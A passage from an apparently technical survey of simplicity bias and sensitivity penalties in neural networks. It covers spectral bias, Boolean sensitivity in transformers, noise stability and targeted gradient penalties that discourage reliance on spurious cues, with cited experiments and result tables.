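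Every other linear classifier has the same problem, because the attack subtracts more from the margin per unit of weight (0.5) than an input adds on average (0.02), as with the weak features in Tsipras's model. Using fewer inputs reduces the attack's effect but also makes the classifier less accurate, so linear classifiers face a trade-off between accuracy and robustness that the task doesn't require. Rounding each input to +1 or −1 before adding removes the trade-off, because an input lowered from 1 to 0.5 still rounds to 1.

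A continuous version of rounding doubles each input and clips the result at ±1. It is flat at the data and has a slope of 2 between −0.5 and 0.5, whereas the plain sum has a slope of 1 everywhere. The more robust rule therefore has more linear pieces and a larger Lipschitz constant. A gradient penalty at the training examples would favour it over the plain sum, but a limit on the Lipschitz constant of each rounding step might rule it out.

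Rounding is only slightly more complex than adding, so Nakkiran gives a more extreme example. The input is a string of bits z and one extra number, 0.1·g(z), and the label is g(z), which is 0 or 1. The function g is so irregular that any program that runs much faster than exponential time predicts it little better than guessing. A standard classifier can read the label from the extra number. An attacker who can change each input by 0.1 can erase that number but can't make a 0 bit indistinguishable from a 1, so a robust classifier has to compute g.

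In this example, low sensitivity favours the harder feature. A score based on the extra number needs a slope of 10 to turn a difference of 0.1 into a difference of 1. Bit strings with different labels are at least 1 apart, so some function of the bits can separate the labels by 1 with a slope of only 1, even though flipping a single bit can change its answer. Nakkiran doesn't expect functions this hard to occur in nature, but suggests that g need only be too hard for the networks in use.

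The collapse in Shah's experiment probably has a different cause from the one this argument proposes, even though it looks like what the argument predicts. Nakkiran distinguishes the complexity of the robust classifier from the amount of data or computation needed to find it. Shah's wider networks withstood larger attacks, which suggests that size mattered up to a point. But even the narrower networks could represent the maximum-margin classifier, so the difficulty seems to have been finding it.

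### Low frequencies come first

Any reasonably well-behaved function can be written as a sum of waves. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles over the input range. The network learned the slow waves before the fast ones, even when the fast ones were up to ten times as high. They call this tendency spectral bias. (The height here is that of a wave in the output. It has nothing to do with how much a feature changes the input, which determined reliance in the earlier linear examples.)

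Part of their explanation is a limit they derive on the strength of each frequency in a ReLU network. The limit shrinks as frequency rises and grows with the Lipschitz constant, which bounds the network's slope. The weights, and with them the Lipschitz constant, can grow only gradually during training, so the network learns high frequencies later. In the experiment, the spectral norms of the layers did rise as the network fitted higher frequencies.

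The effect also appears with handwritten digits. Rahaman and colleagues added waves to the training labels and tested the networks against the original labels. Slow waves worsened the networks' best test results, but fast waves hardly affected them because the networks learned the true labels before they learned the fast waves.

A gradient penalty acts directly on the same frequencies. The average squared slope of the wave a·sin(2πkx) is 2π²k²a², so a wave ten times as fast adds 100 times as much to the penalty. *Fourier Basis Density Model* (2024) uses the corresponding formula for a sum of waves, in which each frequency contributes separately. Suppose the target contains a wave of height A. Minimizing squared error plus λ times the squared slope, averaged over evenly spread inputs, gives a learned wave of height

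a = A / (1 + λ·(2πk)²).

| Frequency k | Share of the wave learned, λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% |
| 5 | 91% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 25 | 29% |
| 50 | 9% |

Standard training eventually learned all these frequencies in the sine-wave experiment, because spectral bias only delays the high ones. With a gradient penalty, the solution with the lowest total loss leaves out most of the high-frequency waves, so longer training can't add them.

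When the inputs are not evenly spread, the penalty no longer treats each frequency separately. In *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) derive a general formula in which the data distribution mixes the frequencies. Like a gradient penalty, Gaussian noise in the inputs and hidden layers of their networks discouraged high-frequency functions and gave classifiers larger margins.

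The frequency of a function is different from the frequency of patterns in an image. For example, a score that adds pixels with alternating signs responds only to very fine detail, but it is linear, so it is about as simple as a function can be. The two can also be controlled separately. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) penalizes the share of the input gradient in chosen bands of image frequency, which can make a network insensitive to either coarse or fine patterns. An ordinary l2 gradient penalty treats all bands alike. It still tends to favour coarse patterns in photographs, because these usually vary more from picture to picture, so a network can use them with a smaller gradient.

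### When simplicity helps

Simplicity bias can protect a network from shortcuts as well as lead it to them. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as choosing the rule that gives the shortest description of the training labels. The total length for N examples is

bits to describe the rule + N · (extra bits per label caused by its errors).

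Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.2 extra bits to encode each label. The intended rule takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.05 extra bits per label, and a rule that also exploits complicated background cues takes 10,000 bits and needs none. The shortcut has the shortest total length up to 6,000 examples. Beyond that, more data helps by making the intended rule the shortest, but past 180,000 examples it hurts by making the complicated rule the shortest.

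To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. They used colour as a simple spurious cue and a bank of small watermark patterns as a complicated one. They estimated the length of each rule from how quickly a network learned it. Across many versions of the task, the amount of data at which a network switched features correlated with the predicted amount at 0.976. The theory assumes that each rule uses separate features, but the networks shifted gradually from one to another.

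Teney and colleagues changed the simplicity bias by replacing ReLU with activation functions that they searched for to get the best accuracy on held-out data. Each function was a curve drawn through about 50 points. They measured each network's complexity by the total rise and fall of its output along straight lines between training examples, which is a kind of sensitivity.

For image classification, the search for better activation functions gained little over ReLU and, when it started from ReLU, found a function much like GELU. When networks predicted the digit as a number instead of a category, the best activation functions made them more complex and clearly more accurate. Across 16 datasets of tabular data, such as electricity records, learned activation functions closed the usual gap between neural networks and decision trees. In tables, a small change in one entry can require an abrupt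 change in the answer, so a strong sensitivity penalty would probably do harm there, even when no shortcut is involved.

They also returned to images that combine a digit with a photograph, this time with ten classes. A ReLU network relied on the digit and was at chance when only the photograph predicted the label. A different activation function shifted reliance toward the photograph, but with long enough training the network went back to relying on the digit. They found that function using validation images in which only the photograph was informative, so they had to know in advance which feature they wanted the network to use.

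### Smoother networks and image frequencies

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) argue in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* that total sensitivity is a crude measure of complexity, because a simple function with large outputs can have the same total sensitivity as a complex one. They instead divide a network's sensitivity to coarse image patterns by its sensitivity to fine ones, and treat a higher ratio as a stronger simplicity bias. The ratio compares sensitivity across image frequencies, so it is only an indirect guide to the function's complexity.

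They applied it to CLIP, a family of OpenAI models trained to match images with text. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 version, which they fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with activation functions of different smoothness. New-photo accuracy is measured on CIFAR-10.1, a later test set for the same classes.

| Activation | Coarse-to-fine sensitivity | Accuracy on new photos | Accuracy under PGD attack |
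|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.59 | 90.20% | 41.21% |
| Slightly smoothed | 2.01 | 90.90% | 40.68% |
| Smoother | 2.24 | 91.35% | 28.07% |
| Smoothest of the four | 2.39 | 92.30% | 26.59% |

As the ratio rose, accuracy on new photographs improved and accuracy under attack fell. The best amount of smoothing also depended on the data and was lower for photographs from wildlife cameras than for CIFAR-10. Chang and colleagues conclude that robustness to most gradient-based attacks benefits from higher complexity, in line with Nakkiran's argument.

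The attack results may partly reflect weak attacks. The ReLU network's accuracy was 41% under PGD but 88% under BIM, which takes the same kind of repeated gradient steps with the same size limit. Smoother activation functions may also give an attacker more useful gradients, which alone could make the smoother networks look less robust. Smoothing an activation function is different from penalizing the input gradient. Sensitivity to coarse patterns hardly changed, and none of these networks had adversarial training.

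### Which simplicity a sensitivity penalty favours

In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) compared several measures of simplicity in a network trained for robustness. Elimadi continued training GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on ordinary text, either with or without adversarial changes to the numbers that represent each word. Both versions still identified with over 99% accuracy which of two people in a sentence was the recipient of something.

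On that task, 1,196 sparse autoencoder features were active in the robust model, compared with 1,612 in the standard one. Elimadi then looked for the smallest set of internal connections that reproduced a given share of each model's performance.

| Share of performance reproduced | Connections, standard | Connections, robust |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
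| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model had fewer active features, but whether its mechanism was smaller depended on how completely that mechanism had to reproduce the model's behaviour. Robust training can therefore simplify a network by one measure without simplifying it by another.

A sensitivity penalty reinforces the preference for low frequencies and gentle slopes. It opposes the preference for few linear pieces when a feature with few pieces has narrow gaps, or when combining many features would give a wider margin. The penalty has no fixed relation to description length. For example, a program for a wave of frequency 50 is hardly longer than one for a wave of frequency 5, but the higher-frequency wave adds 100 times as much to the penalty.

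Simplicity bias and the penalty both favor a shortcut that is easy to compute and large in the image, such as the water in Waterbirds. When a cue is easy to compute but faint, simplicity bias still favors it, while the penalty discourages the network from using it. Shah's experiment suggests that training may then fail altogether instead of learning a more complex feature.

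## What does low sensitivity do in transformers, where inputs are discrete?

Most of the evidence so far comes from images, where a pixel can change by an arbitrarily small amount. Language models, most of which are transformers, receive text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One token can replace another, but with no intermediate values, so an input gradient doesn't describe a change that could occur in the data. Many studies of sensitivity in transformers therefore use strings of bits, where researchers can measure sensitivity exactly and compare the rule a network learned with the correct one.

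### Counting flips

The Boolean sensitivity of a function of bits is the number of single-bit flips that change its output, averaged over all inputs. A function that copies the first bit has a sensitivity of 1, because only flipping that bit changes the output. For the majority of three bits, no single flip changes the answer for 000 or 111. For each of the other six inputs, such as 001, the majority changes only if you flip one of the two matching bits, so two flips count. The average is (2 × 0 + 6 × 2)/8 = 1.5. Parity is whether the number of ones is even. Every flip changes it, so the parity of n bits has a sensitivity of n. For strings of 101 bits, copying the first bit has a sensitivity of 1, majority about 8, and parity 101.

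If the bits are written as +1 and −1, parity is simply their product, and every function of bits is a weighted sum of such products. The majority of three is

½·x1 + ½·x2 + ½·x3 − ½·x1·x2·x3.

Squaring each weight, multiplying the square by the number of bits in its product, and adding the results gives the sensitivity again: 3 × ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5. Low sensitivity therefore means that most of the weight is on products of few bits, much as a smooth curve consists mostly of low-frequency waves.

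If a function outputs only 0 or 1, lowering its sensitivity always means changing some of its answers. But a network that computes such a function also produces a score, so penalizing the score's sensitivity could make the network less confident without changing its answers.

### What replaces a small change

A token's number is only a label. Token 500 is no closer in meaning to token 501 than to token 30,000, so a small change in the number isn't a small change in meaning. To test sensitivity, researchers instead flip a bit, swap a token for a random one, or add random noise to a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network.

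Changing one token can change the right answer. Removing "not" from a film review, for example, may reverse its verdict. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), which describes sensitivity as an analogue of smoothness, studies an extreme case. In its graph-search task, changing one target token changes the whole answer, so a network that ignored that token could not solve the task.

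In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) prefer adding noise to embeddings over substituting random tokens, because a random token may lie far from the original, while they can control the size of the noise. In their main language tests, however, they normalized the embeddings so that a typical entry had a size of about 1, then added much larger noise, with a standard deviation of 3.9. (A standard deviation of 2 gave similar results.) A noisy embedding also usually matches no token, so the measurement covers inputs that the network would never receive from real text.

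### The preference for low sensitivity

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) measured the sensitivity of many networks with random weights. Transformers were far more likely to have very low sensitivity than LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time. With the starting weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity, but transformers had less. Transformers were also less sensitive than LSTMs after training on bit strings with random labels.

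Vasudeva and colleagues found the same difference on real text. They trained an LSTM and a RoBERTa-style transformer from scratch, with the same number of layers, to judge whether two sentences or two questions mean the same thing. Adding noise to one token changed the LSTM's answer 15% of the time for sentences and 9% for questions, compared with 0.2% and 3% for the transformer.

Part of the reason is that attention averages information over positions. In a string of n bits, one bit typically contributes about 1/n of the average, so flipping it barely moves the result. To compute parity, a transformer has to turn this tiny difference into a complete reversal. It can do so with very large weights, or with layer normalization, a step that divides a layer's values by their spread and so magnifies them when they are nearly equal. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for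 Transformers?*, prove that, with weights of limited size, parity needs more and more magnification as strings get longer, and that small changes to the weights usually destroy it. For a transformer that outputs +1 or −1, a tiny random change to the weights changes the output on very long strings by an average squared amount of at least

(average sensitivity)/n,

minus a correction that is negligible for wide networks. This bound is 1 for parity. For majority and for copying one bit, it approaches zero. A transformer that computes parity therefore sits in a very sharp minimum of the loss, surrounded by weights that give different functions, which would explain why training rarely finds it. In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity and hardly at all for the less sensitive functions.

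The same preference affects what a transformer infers from incomplete data. Hahn and Rofin generated random functions of ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. Even without an explicit penalty on sensitivity, the transformers learned functions that were less sensitive than the ones that produced the labels. The fewer examples they were trained on, the less sensitive the learned functions were.

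Parity becomes easy if the network can write down intermediate results. It can output the parity of the bits read so far, so each step depends only on the previous result and the next bit. Each step's sensitivity therefore stays constant as the string gets longer, and sharpness remained low even at about 300 bits. So a sensitivity penalty would discourage parity strongly if applied to the final answer, but much less if applied to each written step.

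Hahn and Rofin's theorems are about very long inputs and the shape of the loss, not how training proceeds. They also apply only to transformers that read the whole string at once and output a single value.

### Random weights and insensitive strings

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, look beyond the average. They ask how many strings are completely insensitive, meaning that no single flip changes the answer. If a transformer's weights come at random from a bounded region, they prove that with probability 1 the number of insensitive strings is at least

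N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

for every sufficiently large length N, where D is the width of the network and L the number of layers. Parity has no insensitive strings. Neither does the function that copies the first bit, although its average sensitivity is only 1. Random weights therefore almost never compute either function on long inputs. Majority has exponentially many insensitive strings, so the theorem does not exclude it, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that random weights have a positive chance of computing it.

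They stress that the result is asymptotic, since transformers reliably learn to copy the first bit at practical lengths. How long the inputs must be depends on the network. With the dimensions of the language model LLaMA 7B (D = 4,096 and L = 32), the formula gives about N^59. This exceeds the total number of strings, 2^N, for inputs of up to about 535 bits, so the guarantee cannot hold for inputs that short. Practical transformers also add a small constant in layer normalization to avoid dividing by zero. Kövér and colleagues prove that, with this constant, any given transformer whose scores must clear a fixed margin fails to compute any non-constant function once inputs are long enough, though real transformers do compute such functions on the inputs they receive.

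The proof also applies to networks with random weights, not trained ones. Kövér and colleagues cite theory suggesting that networks generalize more easily to functions that many weight settings produce. In their experiments, the bias toward low sensitivity persisted after training.

### Which of two cues a transformer uses

Vasudeva and colleagues tested whether low sensitivity determines which cue a transformer relies on. They made artificial sentences with two cues that each predicted the label perfectly. One cue was a special token that appeared only with that label. The other was a majority among a larger set of common tokens. They trained a transformer with a single attention layer and tested it on sentences in which the special token pointed to the wrong label.

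In one dataset, each sentence contained three special tokens, and the common tokens were split three to two. A single swap could reverse the majority but not remove all the special tokens, so the rule based on the special token was less sensitive. The network relied on that rule, and its accuracy fell to zero on the test with wrong special tokens. In another, each sentence had one special token and the common tokens were split twelve to five, so a swap could remove the special token but not reverse the majority. The network relied on the common tokens, and its accuracy stayed high.

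The network therefore did not simply rely on whichever cue involved fewer kinds of token. But in both datasets the less sensitive cue also had more net tokens in its favour, 3 against 1 in the first and 7 against 1 in the second. Training may have favoured it for that reason, just as gradient descent favoured the feature with the larger amplitude in the linear examples.

### Noise that hides the right rule

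Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, tested the effect of an explicit loss term that changes the pressure on sensitivity. They computed each label from a clean string of bits, flipped some of the bits at random, and trained a transformer on the noisy strings with the original labels. They wanted to know whether it would still learn the rule for clean inputs.

For some rules, such as parity or the majority of an odd number of bits, the best guess from a noisy string is the rule's answer for that string as it stands. Transformers learned such rules from noisy data better than LSTMs did, and on several majority tasks the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs. For most rules, however, noise changes the best guess, usually to a less sensitive function. A random function of n bits has an average sensitivity of about 0.5n when n is large. Peters and colleagues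 derive a formula for the best guess, which has an average sensitivity of about 0.34n when each bit flips with probability 0.2. In 3,200 training runs on random functions, transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs but generally failed to learn the rule for clean ones.

That failure could simply be successful training on the wrong objective. To isolate the preference for low sensitivity, Peters and colleagues searched for a rule whose accuracy on noisy inputs almost equals that of a less sensitive alternative. Each example had 14 bits, of which eight determined the label. The label was 1 if exactly three or four of those eight were on, and each input bit then flipped with probability 0.2. When two of the eight are on in the noisy string, the clean string had three or four on 51.8% of the time, so the best guess is 1, even though a clean string with two on would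 be labeled 0. The less sensitive rule, called the trap, therefore also answers 1 when two are on. The figures below follow from these definitions.

| Rule | Number of bits on for answer 1 | Sensitivity | Accuracy, noisy inputs | Accuracy, clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 or 4 | 3.5 | 62.0% | 100% |
| Trap | 2, 3 or 4 | 2.625 | 62.4% | 89.1% |

The researchers trained small transformers and LSTMs on 10,000 noisy examples. They chose training settings that let most networks learn the rule from clean data, so the networks had enough capacity. The transformers moved toward the trap, though a few came much closer to the target. The LSTMs also failed, but they did so by memorizing the training examples.

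Peters and colleagues then added a term to the transformers' loss,

−λ·(estimated sensitivity of the network).

The abstract calls this term a penalty on high-sensitivity solutions, but the minus sign makes it a reward for sensitivity, which matches the main text's explanation. Only a reward makes sense here, because the target is more sensitive than the trap. With λ = 1, the vast majority of runs ended much closer to the target. Other values of λ worked less well, and the useful range was narrow.

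Peters and colleagues plot each run's accuracy but give no averages. On noisy inputs, all the networks scored roughly 50% to 60%, with or without the reward, so ordinary validation could hardly have shown which rule a network had learned. The networks differ on clean inputs, where one that computes the trap exactly is wrong whenever two of the eight bits are on.

The reward had little effect when the trap was clearly better on noisy data. In another task, each input had 30 bits, and the label was 1 if at least two of the four relevant bits were on. Each bit flipped with probability 0.32. The best guess is then 1 unless all four relevant bits are off in the noisy input. That rule is right on 70.2% of noisy inputs. The target is right on 68.0%, which is worse than always answering 1 (68.8%). Peters and colleagues tried many values of λ, but no network came close to learning the target.

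The first experiment is good evidence that a sensitivity term can change the function a network learns. The target and the trap give different answers on 28 of the 256 settings of the eight bits, and no rescaling turns one into the other. The experiment does not show a change of features, because both rules count the same eight bits and differ only in their threshold. The preference for low sensitivity may not be the only reason the network learns the trap. Among 10,000 noisy examples, about 1,094 have two relevant bits on, and about 566 of those have the label 1, so the ordinary loss also slightly favours the trap.

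The noise in this experiment had a similar effect to a penalty on high sensitivity, although nobody added one. Like the Gaussian noise in Bishop's result, bit flips favour less sensitive rules, and here the network learned a simpler rule instead of the one the designers wanted. Peters and colleagues caution that they studied only independent flips at fairly high rates, which may not occur in natural data.

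### Rewarding stability under noise

Boolean sensitivity measures the effect of flipping one bit at a time. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) instead perturbs all inputs at once. For a function with outputs of +1 and −1, noise stability is the average of f(X)·f(Y), where Y is a noisy copy of X and each bit of Y has correlation ρ with the matching bit of X. Flipping each bit with probability 0.2 gives ρ = 0.6. The stability is then 0.6 for a function that copies one bit, 0.50 for the majority of three bits and 0.22 for the parity of three. It is only 0.006 for the parity of ten bits, because each additional bit multiplies the stability of a parity by ρ.

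One reason for the new measure is that average sensitivity adds up the influence of all tokens, which hides the differences between them. In GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa, a few tokens had much more influence than the rest, and the first and last tokens had the most.

Haris and colleagues turn stability into a training term. For each input X, they make a copy Y by keeping each token with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and otherwise drawing a random one. They then minimize

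loss − γ·Σ p_i(X)·p_i(Y),

where p_i is the probability that the network gives to answer i. The term needs one extra forward pass per training step. The sum is largest when the network is certain of the same answer for both inputs, so it rewards confidence as well as stability.

They tested it on tasks that show grokking, where accuracy on new examples jumps long after the network has fitted its training data. For adding two numbers modulo 113, the jump came after about 3,300 training steps instead of 4,500, which is 27% fewer steps, or the 36% increase in speed that the paper gives. They report a speed-up of about 35% for the parity of two or three bits with some wrong labels. A small transformer trained to predict text from Wikipedia reached 70% accuracy in about 1,000 steps instead of 4,000, though with a vocabulary of only 500 tokens and 1,000 training examples.

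The faster training is surprising because the term often rewards a network for keeping its output the same when the correct answer has changed. The addition experiments used ρ = 0.25, which keeps each token 62.5% of the time, so at least one of the two numbers changes more often than not, and this usually changes the correct sum. Parity also has low stability, and without the term a network's stability fell during training toward the value for the true rule. On these tasks, the term seems to have changed how quickly training found a rule that generalizes, but not which rule it found.

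Vasudeva and colleagues penalized the squared change in an image transformer's outputs when they added noise to one patch of the picture. The network became more accurate on corrupted photographs, particularly blurred and noisy ones. It also became less sensitive to random changes in its weights. The average change in its output fell by 77%, but the share of predictions that changed fell by only 26%, so some of this improvement may reflect smaller outputs rather than different decisions.

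### Shortcuts in fine-tuned language models

Developers usually adapt a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Haris and colleagues cite a noise-stability penalty that Hang Hua and colleagues proposed for fine-tuning in 2023. The experiments by Haris and colleagues measure training speed and stability, not reliance on shortcuts, and Vasudeva and colleagues applied their penalty only to images. Elimadi's adversarially trained GPT-2 came closer to ordinary fine-tuning, but that study counted features and connections. None of these experiments shows whether a smoothness penalty makes a fine-tuned language model rely more or less on a misleading cue.

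The Boolean examples suggest that it could do either. Suppose a review contains three opinion words, each positive or negative with equal probability, and sometimes the word "not", which reverses the majority verdict. Adding or removing "not" always changes the correct answer, and flipping an opinion word changes it for 1.5 of the three words on average, so the correct rule has a sensitivity of 2.5. A shortcut that ignores "not" has a sensitivity of 1.5. If 5% of the training reviews contain "not", the shortcut is wrong on those reviews. If the loss is the error rate plus λ times the sensitivity, the shortcut has a lower loss than the correct rule when λ exceeds 0.05.

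The penalty would instead discourage the shortcut if the shortcut were a single word, such as a director's name, and the real evidence were many opinion words that clearly agreed. Swapping one opinion word would then rarely change the verdict, but swapping the name would remove the shortcut.

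## Can a penalty be aimed at one chosen cue?

An ordinary sensitivity penalty treats all input directions alike. It suppresses features that need a steep slope to produce a given output, whether or not they are misleading. Designers who know which cue is misleading can instead penalize sensitivity to that cue and leave the network free to respond to everything else.

### Weighting the directions

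Take the earlier linear example in which a core feature of amplitude 1 and a spurious feature of amplitude 3 both predict the label perfectly. Any weights with w1 + 3·w2 = 1 fit the data. Suppose training minimizes

a·w1² + b·w2²

instead of penalizing both weights equally. The core feature then supplies a share b/(b + 9a) of the output.

| Penalty on core (a) | Penalty on spurious (b) | Core's share of output | Length of input gradient |
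|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 9 | 50% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 100 | 92% | 0.92 |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.33 |

The spurious feature needs nine times the penalty just to bring its share down to half, because its amplitude is larger. Penalizing only that feature makes the model ignore it completely, but the resulting model is the least smooth in the table, about three times as steep as the evenly penalized one.

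### Marking the irrelevant pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned this idea into a loss for neural networks. Each training example n comes with a mask A, which has a 1 for every input value d that should not matter and a 0 elsewhere. The loss is

classification loss + λ1·Σ (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ log p_nk)² + λ2·‖θ‖²,

where the outer sum runs over examples and input values, and the inner sum runs over the predicted probabilities p_nk of all classes k. A mask of all zeros leaves only an ordinary weight penalty. A mask of all ones gives an untargeted gradient penalty.

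Because the penalty uses log probabilities, a network can't reduce it by adding the same function to every logit. With two classes, the penalized slope is 1 − 2p times the slope of the difference between the logits, where p is the probability of one class. The penalty therefore stays strong on confident predictions, where a penalty on the loss gradient weakens.

The first test used 5-by-5 grids of coloured pixels that two rules classify equally well. One rule is that the four corners match, and the other is that the three middle pixels of the top row all differ. The network consistently learned the corner rule, but it switched to the top-row rule when Ross and colleagues penalized its sensitivity to the corners. This took masks marking the corners as irrelevant on about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, though 50 were enough when every training batch included some masked examples.

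In Decoy MNIST, each handwritten digit has a grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade reveals the digit in training but is random in the test set. Standard training reached 55% test accuracy. With the patches masked, accuracy was 96%, the same as the same network reached on digits without patches.

Masks give the network information that the labels lack. On the coloured pictures, a network with everything but the corners masked reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. The strength λ1 is harder to choose, because validation data with the same shortcut will not reveal the problem. Ross and colleagues recommend raising it until the penalty and the classification loss are about equally large. (Not every "selective" penalty targets a misleading cue: Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization*,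 want adversarial robustness and more readable gradient maps.)

### Flat at the examples, steep in between

A zero gradient at every training example does not mean that the network ignores the cue. Suppose the cue x2 is always +1 or −1 in training, and the network outputs

(3·x2 − x2³)/2.

The output equals x2 at both values, so it depends entirely on the cue, yet its slope is zero at both.

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) tested a small network with two inputs, penalizing its gradient only on the irrelevant one. This made the decision boundary insensitive to that input at the training points, but the boundary still curved with it elsewhere. A strong weight penalty straightened the boundary. They also prove a related result for Gaussian processes, a family of smooth random functions. Making the slope along the irrelevant input zero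 at the training points removes the dependence elsewhere only if the functions are already very smooth. A targeted penalty may therefore need to be combined with an untargeted one, which also suppresses useful features.

Their alternative is adversarial training in which the attacker can change only the masked pixels. They compared the methods on three datasets with known cues: a harder Decoy MNIST, where the digit and a colour-coded block sit side by side in random order; plant leaves, photographed on backgrounds that hint at the label; and skin lesions, where coloured patches appear only in harmless cases. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

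| Training | Decoy MNIST | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Masked gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Attacks on masked pixels | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Both | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

The gradients help explain why the two methods work so well together on Decoy MNIST. Under the masked penalty, the median gradient on the decoy had a length of only 0.0023, but this was still 26% of the length of the gradient on the digit, because the penalty had flattened the network's response to both. A network trained with guaranteed limits on the effect of changing the decoy had a much larger decoy gradient, 6.7, but it was only 5% as long as the digit gradient. Reliance on the decoy depends on this ratio, so a small decoy gradient can be misleading.

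Large masked regions are harder to suppress than small ones. Heo and colleagues analyze a linear model with one noisy core feature and D irrelevant inputs that all equal the label. Training adds random noise to the irrelevant inputs. If the core feature's noise has variance 1/K, the irrelevant inputs get D/(D + K) of the total weight. With K = 100, one irrelevant input gets about 1%, but 100 of them together get half. A network may therefore still rely on a background that covers thousands of pixels under noise that would stop it from relying on a small patch.

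Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient penalty but apply it around each training example as well:

L(x, y) + λ·max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over all ξ with ‖ξ‖ below a limit,

where m is the mask and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. On Decoy MNIST with grey patches, worst-group accuracy was 85.4% with the original masked penalty and 94.7% with a version that computes an upper bound on the maximum. On skin lesions, it rose from 63.0% to 71.5% with the same version, and to 78.2% with one that samples random points ξ. The methods can work with masks on only 20% of the training examples. Ghitu and colleagues report no results for the upper-bound version on their text dataset or their ImageNet-based one, where they used the sampling version and one that searches for the maximum by gradient steps.

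### Cues that have no pixels of their own

A pixel mask can't separate a cue from an object that occupies the same pixels. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, instead penalize a direction inside the network. They collect examples with and without the cue and use the covariance between the cue and each unit's activity in a chosen layer to define a direction h. Writing a for the layer's activity, they fine-tune the network with the penalty

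(∇f(a) · h)²,

which is zero when a small step along h leaves the output unchanged. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a VGG-16 image network on pictures that contain the cue.

| Cue | Standard | Pixel mask | Direction inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp on a photograph | 43.5 | 49.6 | 62.6 |
| Collar, when predicting hair colour | 82.8 | 91.2 | 92.6 |
| Brightness of a hand X-ray | 49.8 | 49.8 | 77.7 |
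| Message hidden in a skin image's lowest bits | 34.9 | 42.8 | 57.0 |

Brightness affects the whole image, so its mask has to cover every pixel, which makes the penalty untargeted. The untargeted penalty did not help VGG-16, but penalizing sensitivity along the brightness direction recovered nearly all the lost accuracy (the standard network scored 78.8% on unaltered X-rays).

The method freezes the layers up to the one where it defines h, so it can change how much later layers use a feature, but not which features the earlier layers compute. The method also depends on finding the right direction. Directions from common classifiers such as support vector machines corrected the network less well than those from the covariance method. Their cosine similarity with the average change in activity when the cue appeared was below 0.6, compared with over 0.9 for the covariance method. If the cue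 shares its direction with useful features, the penalty suppresses those too. On skin images without the hidden message, one network's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 78.7%.

Sometimes the cue is not an input at all. Gao, Gales and Knill (2026), in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, study networks that grade learners' spoken English from audio or transcripts. Learners might raise their scores just by talking for longer, but response length is not one of the network's inputs, so there is no direct gradient with respect to it. They therefore minimize

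−ρ(predicted score, human score) + λ·ρ(predicted score, length),

where ρ is a rank correlation. Human scores also correlate with word count, at 0.66, so they can set λ to match the human correlation or go below it to discourage cheating. Correlation isn't reliance, though. A network that judged only grammar would still tend to give longer answers higher scores if better speakers talk more.

### Letting the labels choose the direction

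All these methods need someone to identify the cue. *Shortcut Invariance* tries to identify it from the training labels, on the assumption that shortcuts correlate more strongly with the labels than core features do. It trains an encoder and a classifier together. The encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers, with pressure for each number to capture a separate property. In every training batch, the method computes v_i, the absolute correlation of each number z_i with the label, and adds random noise of standard deviation α·v_i to that number. The classifier has to predict the label from the noisy list and give nearly the same output as for the clean one. For small α, the average squared change in the output is approximately

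α²·Σ v_i²·‖J_i‖²,

where J_i contains the slopes of all outputs with respect to z_i. This is a Jacobian penalty that is strongest where the correlation is highest. The noise in the classification loss adds slope and curvature terms with the same weights v_i².

In ColorMNIST, digits below 5 form one class and the rest form the other, 25% of the labels are wrong, and the digit's colour matches the label 90% of the time. The number with the highest correlation (about 0.72) controlled colour. Weighting the noise by correlation raised accuracy on digits with reversed colours from about 10% to nearly 75%, which is what perfect use of shape would give. Adding equal noise to every number did not improve accuracy. Here the direction of the penalty, rather than smoothness in general, determined whether the network gave up the colour shortcut.

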